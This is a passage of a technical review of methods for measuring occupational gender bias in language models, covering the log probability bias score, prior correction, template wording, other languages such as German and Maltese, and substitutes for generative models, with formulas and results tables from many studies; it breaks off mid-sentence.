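The case for a standard other than parity is stronger in medicine, because some diseases are more common in one sex. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) applied the log probability bias score to SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, after training it further on notes about a hospital's intensive care patients. The templates imitate doctors' shorthand, as in "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction", and cover eight topics.

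In SciBERT, the scores for men and women differed significantly on two of the eight topics. After the model was trained on the notes, they differed significantly on seven, all with higher scores for men. For HIV, for example, the male score was 0.62 and the female score was −1.25. Zhang and colleagues point out that a significant difference isn't necessarily unintended bias, because many conditions don't affect men and women equally often. In the hospital's records, 64.6% of the patients with HIV were men.

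Their counterexample is hypertension, which is about equally common in men and women. In the hospital's data, however, 55.8% of patients with the condition were men, and the scores were 0.44 for men and −0.40 for women. A tester who wants a model to match reality therefore has to choose between the hospital's patients and the general population as the standard. The same problem arises with jobs, since the share of women in an occupation varies between countries and over time.

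Differences in disease rates are a good reason not to treat every gap as bias, but they seem to explain little of the gaps for hypertension and mental illness. Men made up about 56% of the patients in the main prediction tasks, and their share of hypertension patients was no higher. If the prior reflects the general mix of patients, a model that mirrored the records should score hypertension near zero, not 0.84 in favour of men. Most patients with mental illness were women, yet the model still shifted towards men.

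Unlike Bartl and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested what systems built on their model would do. They trained classifiers for 57 clinical prediction tasks and compared recall, the share of patients with a condition whom the classifier correctly identifies. Recall differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks and was higher for men in eight of them. A method meant to remove gender information from the model reduced the number of tasks with significant differences to nine. Zhang and colleagues treated the bias scores and the classifiers as separate investigations, so their study offers no evidence that a large score for a disease predicts a large gap in recall.

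### Making the target an explicit choice

Instead of arguing for one standard, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as the distance from whichever distribution the user wants. They took 225 professions from the 2024 US labour statistics, the five BEC-Pro templates plus one of their own, and 11 pairs of gendered words. For masked language models, they computed the increased log probability scores and converted them into a male and a female share for each job. The bias for one job is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $q$ for the desired share and $p$ for the model's share:

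$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} q(g)\,\ln\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}$$

The sum runs over the two genders $g$, and the final score is the average over all jobs. For a job where 90% of workers are women, a model that gives each gender 50% scores 0 when the target is equality and 0.18 when the target is the workforce's gender split. A model that gives women 90% scores 0.26 when the target is equality and 0 when it is the workforce's split.

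These are the averages for the test professions before any debiasing:

| Model | Target: equality | Target: workforce |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.032 | 0.107 |
| BERT-base | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| BERT-large | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0004 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0008 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0009 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.002 | 0.116 |

The three masked language models match neither equality nor the workforce. BERT-base is much closer to the workforce on female-dominated jobs (0.040) than on male-dominated ones (0.270), which is consistent with the BEC-Pro results. The five generative models give women and men almost exactly equal scores, so they are about as far from the workforce as a coin toss would be.

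Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that the generative models have no bias by the equality standard, but their measure may hide bias. For these models they used the loss on the whole sentence, which they link to perplexity. Perplexity averages over tokens, which dilutes the effect of changing one word. If the female version of a six-token sentence were three times as likely as the male one, the split would be about 55% to 45%. The score would be only about 0.002, the same as for the two Qwen models.

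Evidence from another generative model also makes real indifference seem unlikely. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 write short stories about workers in 15 jobs without specifying their gender. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The share of female characters was higher than the share of women in the 2025 US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Each stage of training after the initial one raised the odds of a female character, and by the last stage they were 3.14 times those of the original model. The differences between jobs persisted, so the model wrote more female characters overall without becoming indifferent. Gadhia and colleagues use the workforce figures as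 a reference point but say that models need not match them.

Shrestha and Srinivasan also fine-tuned models towards each target and tested them on professions and templates left out of training. With equality as the target, bias in the masked language models fell by more than 98%. With the workforce as the target, their preferred method reduced it by 60% to 67%, and by 54% and 57% in the two Llama models. The smaller reduction is unsurprising because the model has to get the workforce share right for jobs it wasn't trained on, whereas the equality target is the same for every job.

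One weakness of the workforce scores is that they compare prior-corrected shares with actual workforce shares. If a masked language model favours "he" by 2 to 1 when the job is masked, but gives "he" and "she" equal probability for a job held equally by men and women, the correction makes that job appear 67% female. Shrestha and Srinivasan acknowledge a more basic concern, that real distributions often reflect systemic inequality, and ask users to justify the workforce target case by case.

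### Human judgements as a third standard

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, compared models with people's expectations instead of equality or labour statistics. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun and had annotators label each pair as male-biased or female-biased. They then checked whether six open generative models were calibrated to these labels. A model is calibrated if, among the sentences where it gives its preferred pronoun 80%, the annotators agree with that pronoun about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence:

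$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that agree with the annotators, and $\text{conf}$ is the model's average confidence. On GenderLex, a dataset whose sentences end with the pronoun, GPT-J-6B had the lowest error, at 0.076, and Gemma-2-9B the highest, at 0.327. Gemma also had the highest error on two other datasets, including WinoBias. Its error there was 0.067 for sentences the annotators labelled male and 0.895 for those labelled female, because it was confident in male pronouns almost regardless of the job.

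The labels are uncertain. GenderLex's annotators agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), probably because many of the occupations were rare.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model is fair. If half the labels are male, the error is close to zero both for a model that gives each pronoun 50% in every sentence and for one that always gives the stereotypical pronoun 100%. When Sabir and colleagues adjusted the probabilities on WinoBias with a standard correction, the error fell to about a third, and GPT-J's agreement with the annotators rose from 69.2% to 76.9%. They call the higher agreement an increase in accuracy, but it is agreement with human bias, and they warn that calibration does not remove bias.

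## Do the scores survive a change of wording?

In a model like BERT, every visible word can affect the probability of a hidden pronoun. "[MASK] is a carpenter" describes someone who has the job, "[MASK] works as a carpenter" stresses paid work, and "[MASK] wants to become a carpenter" could describe a schoolchild. The odds of "he" against "she" may differ between these sentences, and so may the odds when the occupation is masked too, so each wording has its own prior. Testers therefore often use several wordings. Shrestha and Srinivasan, for example, added "started a career as" to the five BEC-Pro templates.

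It helps to separate the ways in which wording can change a score. For a job $a$ in a template $T$, let $v(a)$ be the job's general association with "he", $u(T)$ the template's own lean towards "he" when a job is visible, and $u_0(T)$ its lean when the job is masked. A last term, $w(a,T)$, covers anything peculiar to that job in that template. The bias score is then

$$B(a,T) = v(a) + \big[u(T) - u_0(T)\big] + w(a,T)$$

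If the template leans equally with and without the job, the bracket is zero and the prior correction removes that lean. If not, the bracket raises or lowers every job's score by the same amount, so only the last term can change the order of the jobs. In the earlier invented example with four jobs, a wording that added 1.5 to each score would put three of them on the male side instead of one.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

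Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote published templates for four tasks and measured the bias again. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, swapped in synonyms or altered the punctuation, and kept the versions that a majority of a small group of experts approved. They used RoBERTa throughout.

One of the four tasks was the log probability bias score itself, applied to character traits instead of jobs. As in 2019, the result is the percentage of traits that lean male:

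| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "T is A" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "T was A" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "T can be described as A" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The other two rewordings were "tends to be" and "is prone to being". A tester who used only the past tense would conclude that RoBERTa associates most traits with men, while one who used only "can be described as" would conclude that it associates nearly all of them with women.

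However, the two columns are never more than five points apart, while the rows differ by more than 60 points. We would expect this if the wording mainly moved the zero point for all traits together. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that single templates are unreliable, which is clearly right for counts of attributes on each side of zero. The main 2019 figures for job titles, skills and traits were all such counts. The percentages don't show whether the traits kept their order, so they are little help in judging comparisons between one attribute and another.

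The other three tasks used versions of RoBERTa that Seshadri and colleagues had fine-tuned, and wording mattered there too:

- **Sentiment analysis.** The test checks whether a system rates sentences about men and women differently, using seven templates such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]". Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the verdict. Nine of these only lost statistical significance, which a small shift can cause, three gained it, and one reversed the direction of the bias.
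- **Inference.** The system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "An accountant bought a car" implies neither "A man bought a car" nor "A woman bought a car", so the right answer is always "neutral". With the original template, the system answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. In the passive voice, it did so 17.5 points more often.
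- **Toxicity detection.** The test adds up how far the error rate for each identity group lies from the overall rate. Averaged over 43 rewordings, the total for false alarms fell from 7.69 to 5.78, while the total for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

The inference result is the most serious of the three because it is a large reversal in a test that involves occupations. But it rests on one original template and three rewordings.

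*Bias and Volatility* (2024) reports BERT's gender predictions for six individual occupations in ten short sentences. BERT predicted that a stylist was male in "The stylist explained that" and female in "The stylist confirmed that". These probabilities are not corrected for the prior, and a small change can reverse the prediction for a job with nearly even odds. Still, a finding that BERT associates stylists with men would depend on the choice of verb.

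### Do neutral templates agree with one another?

May and colleagues chose bland sentences for SEAT, hoping that the words around the inserted term would hardly matter. Delobelle and colleagues tested this on nine supposedly neutral templates. Eight came from SEAT, such as "This is the ___", and the ninth was "The ___ is a [MASK]", which Kurita and colleagues had used to obtain word vectors. Two sentences with real content served as controls.

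Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions for each gender from lists of stereotypically male and female professions. They computed SEAT scores for the sets in each template and correlated the scores across templates. The correlations were very weak and sometimes negative, whereas neutral templates should have agreed almost perfectly. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation. Agreement improved when the researchers used the vector of the inserted word instead of the vector of BERT's start token.

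This is indirect evidence about the log probability bias score, which uses no vectors. The test was also harsh, because random sets from the same list have similar averages and even small errors can reorder them. Scores for individual jobs as different as nurse and mechanic would probably have agreed better.

A second experiment bears more directly on probabilities. Delobelle and colleagues compared the words that the model predicts for the gap in each template, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from "This is the ___". These are the results for gendered words only:

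| Template | Divergence |
|---|---|
| The seven other SEAT templates | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills." | 0.72 |
| "The ___ is a [MASK]." | 0.83 |
| "The ___ is an engineer." | 1.49 |

The sentence with the masked noun, "The [MASK] is a [MASK]", was further from the bland templates than the sentence about a nurse was. The sentence used for the prior is the same except that it lacks "The", so this result is another reason to doubt that the baseline is free of gender content.

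### What remains without the occupation

If the rest of the sentence has a gender lean of its own, it should still be there when the job is gone. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, with 17 templates that end just before a pronoun. These are some of the averages over their full list of professions:

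| Template | P(he) − P(she) | P(he) / P(she) |
|---|---|---|
| "The [job] wanted that" | 0.006 | 1.98 |
| "The [job] yelled that" | 0.100 | 2.27 |
| "The [job] yelled because" | 0.136 | 2.18 |
| "The [job] cried because" | 0.083 | 1.52 |
| "The [job] drove because" | 0.266 | 4.00 |

For the same occupations, the model's odds of a male word over a female word were much higher in sentences about driving than in sentences about crying. The change of verb accounts for this difference of about 0.97 in log odds.

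Alnegheimish and colleagues also conclude that templates ending in "because" show more bias than those ending in "that", but this depends on the measure. From "yelled that" to "yelled because", the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" grows, but their ratio falls slightly. A pronoun is more likely after "because", which enlarges any difference between the two probabilities. Some of the instability that researchers attribute to templates may therefore come from subtracting probabilities, and a score based on ratios avoids that part.

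When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced the job with "person", most of the gap between the two probabilities remained. In the largest GPT-2 model they tested, the average difference fell from 0.175 to 0.131. It fell to 0.059 when they deleted the job. The result with "person" supports the idea behind the prior correction, since most of the uncorrected gap reflects the model's default preference for "he". But the estimate of that preference depends heavily on whether the job is replaced with "person" or deleted.

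Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, found an even clearer case. They used sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]", and a second version with "someone" in place of the worker. With GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the overall ratio of male to female was 0.51 to 0.48 with the jobs and 0.40 to 0.60 without them, so the remaining objects and actions leaned female. In the recipe sentence, "him" had a share of 0.47 with "chef" and 0.35 with "someone". Both versions lean female, but "chef" raises the log odds of "him" by 0.50.

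They also tried "person" as the neutral word, this time with GPT-J-6B:

| Subject of the sentence | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| The job | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| "Someone" | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| "Person" | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The jobs made the sentences more male than "someone" did and more female than "person" did. Both words seem neutral to a reader, but using one or the other as the zero point would give opposite answers about whether work in general is male.

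Sabir and Sharma also attribute a female lean to the nouns and a male lean to the verbs, after adjusting the model's probabilities with similarities from static word vectors. The male share for verbs ranges from 0.46 to 0.55 depending on which vectors they use, so the lean changes direction. Only the female lean of the nouns looks consistent.

### Adding a sentence of context

A tester can also keep the sentence the same and change the text before it. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* with 360 templates such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The model has to fill the blank with a masculine or a feminine pronoun. Each template mentions a worker and another person, and the blank refers to the worker in half of the templates and to the other person in the rest.

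Kumar and colleagues ran each template on its own and then after a sentence about the same two people. The added sentence used "he" or "she" for the person the blank did not refer to, such as the customer when the blank referred to the mechanic. The customer's gender doesn't indicate the mechanic's, so the model's answer should not have changed. As a control, they used unrelated opening sentences such as "The sky is blue."

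In all five models, the pronoun in the opening sentence caused large shifts, usually towards repeating the same gender. Unrelated openings generally had much smaller effects. Without context, four of the five models chose pronouns in line with human ratings of how feminine each role is. With the opening sentence added, these correlations weakened or disappeared, and only Llama kept a significant correlation, after a masculine pronoun.

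A model that simply repeated the last pronoun would produce some of these shifts. To look for more than that, Kumar and colleagues took 180 pairs of sentences and compared the two possible orders, $o_1$ and $o_2$. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the pronouns in the two sentences, with +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, and let angle brackets stand for averages:

$$\Delta C = \big|\langle X_1X_2\rangle_{o_1} - \langle X_1X_2\rangle_{o_2}\big| - \Big(\big|\langle X_1\rangle_{o_1} - \langle X_1\rangle_{o_2}\big| + \big|\langle X_2\rangle_{o_1} - \langle X_2\rangle_{o_2}\big|\Big)$$

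The first term measures how much the relation between the two pronouns changes with the order. The bracket subtracts the change in each pronoun's own average. If the result is positive, the two choices depend on each other in a way that separate shifts can't explain. The table gives the share of pairs for which this happened, along with the results of a comprehension check:

| Model | Pairs with $\Delta C > 0$ | Correct about whom the blank refers to |
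|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% |

Kumar and colleagues infer that bias in such cases is not a stable quantity but arises anew in each context. Poor comprehension may explain part of the result, however. No model was right more than 74% of the time on the comprehension check, which offered two answers, so guessing would give 50%. A model that confuses the mechanic with the customer might use the customer's pronoun for the mechanic. These models are also small by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may distinguish the two people more reliably. The figures in the first column also depend on pronoun order. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs qualified when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, but only 3% did when it listed the feminine one first.

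A uniform shift towards "she" could explain the lost rank correlations only if it pushed many templates to 0% or 100%, where counts of chosen pronouns no longer differ but log probabilities still would. The experiment is good evidence that isolated sentences are a poor guide to what these models write in longer texts, but weaker evidence that the models' underlying associations disappear.

A prompt's wording can also make it obvious that it is a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) compared prompts about physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, with and without a mention of gender, and with and without an instruction. For each comparison, they added up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" and halved the total, so that 0 means no change and 1 a complete change. Most of their six models averaged about 0.5, which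 means that about half of the probability moved between pronouns. Gao and Kreiss describe this less precisely, as a different pronoun in roughly half of the cases. Prompts that looked like a test of gender bias consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, so many differently worded tests could all be wrong in the same way.

### What averaging can repair

The usual remedy is to average over many templates. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* takes this furthest, with 51 sentence structures and 60 occupations. Its measure, the Mean Absolute Log of Ratio (MALoR), averages the log ratio of "he" to "she" over the $N$ sentences for each job, drops the sign, and averages over the $M$ jobs:

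$$\text{MALoR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

BERT-base scores 1.27, which corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1 in one direction or the other.

How much the averaging helps depends on whether the templates make different mistakes. Suppose that the error of a single template has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and that the errors of any two templates have a correlation of $r$. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

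$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{N}}$$

If the templates' errors are independent, averaging over 51 templates reduces the standard deviation of the error from $\sigma$ for a single template to $0.14\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over five templates reduces it to $0.77\sigma$ and averaging over 51 reduces it only to $0.71\sigma$, because averaging doesn't remove error that the templates share.

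Nearly all of the 51 sentences are about ambition or success, such as "[MASK] dreams of being a good [OCC]" and "[MASK] is determined to be a successful [OCC]". Two appear twice, so only 49 are distinct. If BERT associates ambition with men, that association affects the results from almost every sentence, and MALoR does not subtract a prior to correct for it. A model that made "he" twice as likely as "she" for every job would have a MALoR of 1, even though it did not distinguish nurses from mechanics.

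The same study contains a check on this, because it repeats the test with "his" and "her" in another 51 sentences:

| Model | "he" / "she" | "his" / "her" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT-large | 0.25 | 2.26 |

RoBERTa-base has the second-highest score in the first column and the lowest in the second. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.14, so they rank the models' bias differently. This correlation is a rough estimate because it covers only seven models, but each score averages 51 sentences, so random noise is very unlikely to explain the difference. The pronoun forms and sentence types probably have systematic effects on the scores.

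Some errors come from the job title and affect every sentence that contains it, so rewording the template doesn't help. For instance, RoBERTa and ALBERT split "engineer" into fragments, and "taper" is ambiguous in any template.

Reporting the spread as well as the average at least shows how much the results differ between wordings. In the experiment with character traits, the average of 52.5% for positive traits suggests an almost perfect balance between men and women. But the standard deviation across the four rewordings was 34.5 points, so the average doesn't describe any particular wording. The MALoR study gives standard deviations for repeated debiasing runs but not for its sentences. Even when it is reported, the spread covers only the wordings the tester thought of, so 51 sentences about ambition could produce similar scores that are still misleading.

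To compare jobs, a tester can do better by putting every job into every template and subtracting each template's average score across jobs. This removes both $u(T)$ and $u_0(T)$, however large they are. It leaves the job's own association and its peculiarities in each template. The correlation between the rankings from different templates shows how large those peculiarities are.

A recent study of another kind of bias suggests that such comparisons can be quite stable. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked two commercial models to rate the intelligence of residents at 500 places, using the original prompt and four variants. When the prompt gave the place name, Jev-1.14's ratings correlated with local infant mortality at −0.83 to −0.90 across all five wordings. GPT-6 Luna's correlation varied more, with −0.62 for the original wording and −0.01 for a reversed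 scale, but it never became positive. Its refusals were much more sensitive to wording. When the prompt gave coordinates instead of names, reversing the scale raised the refusal rate from 10% to 61%.

### Natural sentences

Another remedy is to replace templates with sentences that people wrote. Husse and Spitz tried this with Reddit comments, and Alnegheimish and colleagues with Wikipedia. Alnegheimish and colleagues shortened descriptions of occupations into prompts such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where", and measured the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 in templates.

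A smaller gap may partly mean that both pronouns are less likely after "where", so it isn't necessarily more accurate. Replacing the job with "person" left the gap in GPT-2 medium unchanged at 0.042 and raised it in GPT-2 large from 0.038 to 0.050, so the natural prompts hardly isolate the effect of the job title either. Because each job has its own sentence, comparing a silversmith with a tailor also means comparing a sentence about silver with one about clothing. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against calling either method more accurate. A reasonable compromise would be to collect natural sentences that suit almost any worker and insert every job title into each. The sentences would be less artificial than templates, and the words around the title would still be the same for every job.

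## Does the test carry over to other languages and to generative models?

The log probability bias score works in English BERT, but it requires job titles that don't grammatically mark the worker's gender and a model that can use the words on both sides of a gap. Many languages mark gender in job titles, and generative models can't use the words after a gap.

### Job titles with a gender

Bartl and colleagues also wrote BEC-Pro in German and ran it on a German version of BERT. German has separate titles for men and women in most jobs. Many feminine titles add "-in" to the masculine form, as in "Elektriker" and "Elektrikerin" (electrician). "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work" becomes "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag", while the same sentence about a son needs "der Feuerwehrmann".

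These are the mean increased log probability scores, each from 900 sentences:

| Jobs (by US workforce) | Female words | Male words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 2.05 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Balanced | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.78 |
| Male-dominated | 2.14 | 1.46 | 0.68 |

The gaps for female-dominated and male-dominated jobs differed by 2.17 in English but by 0.03 in German, where the gap was largest for balanced jobs. Bartl and colleagues concluded that the German scores don't capture social gender bias.

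The English score compares "he" and "she" in one and the same sentence, but the German score has to compare "er" and "sie" in two different ones. With $a_m$ for the masculine title and $a_f$ for the feminine title, it is

$$B = \ln\frac{P_{\text{target}}(\text{er}\mid a_m)}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{er})} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{target}}(\text{sie}\mid a_f)}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{sie})}$$

"Feuerwehrfrau" ends in the German word for "woman", so the grammar of "[MASK] ist Feuerwehrfrau" strongly favors "sie", even if the model strongly associates firefighting with men. "Feuerwehrmann" does the same for "er". As a target probability approaches 1, the score approaches $\ln(1/P_{\text{prior}})$, which does not depend on the job. If the priors are 0.12 for "sie" and 0.25 for "er", and grammar raises both probabilities to almost 1, every job scores about 2.12 for "sie" and 1.39 for "er". These scores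 are close to the averages in the table.

In this invented example, "sie" scores higher only because its prior is lower. Bartl and colleagues attribute the higher female scores to the feminine ending marking gender more clearly than the plain masculine form does, but the averages are consistent with either explanation.

Comparing jobs with one another gets around several of the score's problems in English because it removes any error that is the same for every job, but it can't recover differences between jobs that grammar has evened out. Using the masculine title for both pronouns doesn't help much either. German speakers do use masculine titles for people of any gender (the generic masculine), but how far the probability of "er" exceeds that of "sie" would then depend on how often writers use a particular title for women, as well as on any stereotype.

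Articles are also a problem. Bartl and colleagues masked the nouns but not the words in front of them, so the baseline for the sentence about the mother still contains the feminine "Meine" and "die". These rule out most male words before the job title is considered.

Puttick and colleagues, whose software covers several European languages, dropped full sentences for this score and put the two words next to each other. That removes the articles and verbs, but the job title keeps its gender. Turkish, one of the languages in their project, has the opposite problem because its pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she", so a tester has to use names or nouns instead.

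### Masking the job instead

Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, turned the BEC-Pro templates round for Maltese. They gave the model the person and masked the job, as in "[X] jaħdem bħala [MASK]" ("[X] works as a [MASK]"). Maltese verbs also show gender, so a woman needs "taħdem" instead of "jaħdem". These are the five most probable answers from BERTu, a BERT model for Maltese:

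| Subject | Jobs, most probable first |
|---|---|
| "Hu" (he) | doctor, teacher, carpenter, lawyer, pioneer |
| John | doctor, teacher, lawyer, messenger, clerk |
| Ġanni | carpenter, sacristan, teacher, fisherman, cook |
| "Hi" (she) | pioneer, teacher, nurse, secretary, doctor |
| Jane | pioneer, teacher, nurse, actress, missionary |
| Ġovanna | pioneer, missionary, teacher, nurse, secretary |

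Nurses and secretaries appear only on the women's lists, and carpenters and lawyers only on the men's. But in this template, the language of a man's name changes the list of jobs more than the gender of the pronoun does. "He" and "she" share three of their five jobs, whereas John and Ġanni, the English and Maltese forms of the same name, share only "teacher".

The lists show the order of the jobs but not their probabilities, so they don't reveal how large the differences are. The titles are also gendered, and two of the answers for "she" are masculine forms ("infermier" and "tabib"). For a proper score, a tester could add up both forms of each title before comparing:

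$$B_{\text{rev}}(a) = \ln\big[P(a_m\mid\text{he}) + P(a_f\mid\text{he})\big] - \ln\big[P(a_m\mid\text{she}) + P(a_f\mid\text{she})\big]$$

This measures how strongly the model links the job to each pronoun, regardless of which form of the title it prefers. A model would still score as biased if the feminine title were too rare in the training text for the model to have learned it.

Other tests were also difficult to translate. In "Hu qatt ma jħobb [MASK]" ("He never liked [MASK]"), the model completed the verb with an ending such as "-ha" ("her") instead of a noun for a thing, so Galea and Borg added an article before the gap. They also used a program to swap the gender of words in Maltese text. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors, because changing one word requires changing others. Pairs of sentences that differ only in gender are therefore much harder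 to produce in Maltese than in English.

### Looking for stereotypes that override grammar

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tests whether models follow German grammar when choosing a pronoun. The first sentence introduces a worker, for example "die Tierärztin" (the female vet), and refers to her as "sie". In the next sentence, the vet says that ___ doesn't work at weekends. Mewes and colleagues filled the gap with "er", "sie" and two gender-neutral pronouns, "xier" and "en", and took the version with the highest average log probability per token as the model's choice. They tested 60 occupations in four grammatical cases, using four masked and three generative models.

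Even without the opening sentence, the models almost always chose "er" after a masculine title and "sie" after a feminine one. This supports the explanation for the German BEC-Pro results, because the title alone is enough to determine the pronoun.

The task became harder when Mewes and colleagues inserted up to five sentences about another person with a different pronoun. Averaged over all versions with an opening sentence, accuracy was 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie", which is not a significant difference. Most errors repeated the other person's pronoun. For "en", accuracy was only 23.5%.

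Mewes and colleagues then checked for which jobs the models most often chose the wrong pronoun. Hairdresser was among the jobs that models linked too often to "ihn" ("him"), and stockbroker was among those they linked too often to "sie". Neither fits the usual stereotype. A job's tendency in one grammatical case also did not correlate significantly with its tendency in another. Mewes and colleagues describe the stereotypes as weak, but the pattern looks more like noise. However, the test only detects stereotypes strong enough to override the grammar, so a model could associate vets with men and still pass.

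### Four substitutes for generative models

A generative model uses only the tokens before a gap, so it gives "He" the same probability at the start of "___ is a programmer" as at the start of "___ is a nurse". Masking the occupation to compute the prior would also change nothing, because the occupation was never part of the input. Puttick and colleagues therefore restrict the score to masked language models.

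The simplest substitute puts the job before the gap. The tester gives the model "The programmer said that", reads the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, and takes the log odds. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) adapts an existing test of this kind that uses fragments such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities of eleven male and eleven female words. Few natural sentences continue "accountant is" with "his" or "girls", so the sums may be tiny, and scaling them to add up to one would hide how small they are.

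Replacing the job with "person" or "someone" gives a baseline a little like the prior. But these two words moved the zero point in opposite directions in GPT-J, so the baseline is no more neutral than the masked sentence. As with BERT, the comparison between jobs doesn't depend on the baseline.

A second substitute compares whole sentences. A generative model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier ones. For two sentences that differ only in the pronoun, the log ratio splits into two parts:

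$$\ln\frac{P(\text{He is a programmer})}{P(\text{She is a programmer})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{He is a})}{P(\text{She is a})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{programmer}\mid\text{He is a})}{P(\text{programmer}\mid\text{She is a})}$$

If "He is a" is twice as likely as "She is a", and "programmer" is five times as likely after "He is a" as after "She is a", the log ratio of the full sentences' probabilities is $\ln 2 + \ln 5 = 2.30$. The $\ln 2$ term, 0.69, is the same for every job. The $\ln 5$ term, 1.61, is the reversed bias score from the section on computing the score.

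This substitute is in one respect better than the original, because all of a generative model's probabilities come from one joint distribution, so Bayes' theorem holds exactly and the two directions must agree. The probability of "He is a" is also a true average over everything that could follow, whereas the masked sentence in BERT only approximates one. Long job titles are easier to handle too, because the tester multiplies the probabilities of their tokens and doesn't need a row of masks. The result still depends on the template. It also shrinks if the tester averages the log probabilities over tokens instead of adding them, as happened with the near-zero scores for the Llama and Qwen models.

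Testers can also ask the model to choose between two answers. Lum and colleagues use sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", ask whom "he" refers to, and compare the probabilities of "physician" and "secretary". They then repeat the question with "she". If the right answer gets a higher probability with "he", gender has influenced the model. But a model that can't resolve the pronoun and gives both answers 50% would look fair too. The order of the options in the prompt can also affect the result, as it did for gpt-oss-20b in the test with the mechanic and the customer.

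The fourth method is to have the model write many texts about a worker and count the male and female characters. This is closest to ordinary use, but someone has to determine each character's gender. Counting pronouns is not enough. Of the stories in which Gadhia and colleagues had specified the character's gender, 15.9% were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. They had another language model label the characters instead, and its label matched the specified gender in 90.5% of the stories.

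In German, the grammatical gender of a noun in the prompt can influence the gender of the character a model describes. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to describe a fictional person, using prompts that mentioned no stereotype. Some prompts used "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and others "der Mensch", which is masculine, although both words can refer to anyone. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, described women in 64% of the texts where the character's gender could be classified, and the character's gender matched the noun's in 80%. If the two nouns were equally common in the prompts, the share of women was about 94% after "Person" and 34% after "Mensch". A test that used only "Person" as a neutral baseline would produce a very different result from one that used only "Mensch".

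### When probabilities and counts agree

For a single next word, probabilities and counts lead to the same result. As Lum and colleagues point out, a tester who samples enough completions and counts the male and female words will arrive at their token probabilities. Suppose that a model gives "he" a probability of 0.12 and "she" 0.03, so that the odds are 4 to 1 and the log odds 1.39. In 1,000 completions, "he" should come next about 120 times and "she" about 30 times. The standard error of the estimated log odds is roughly

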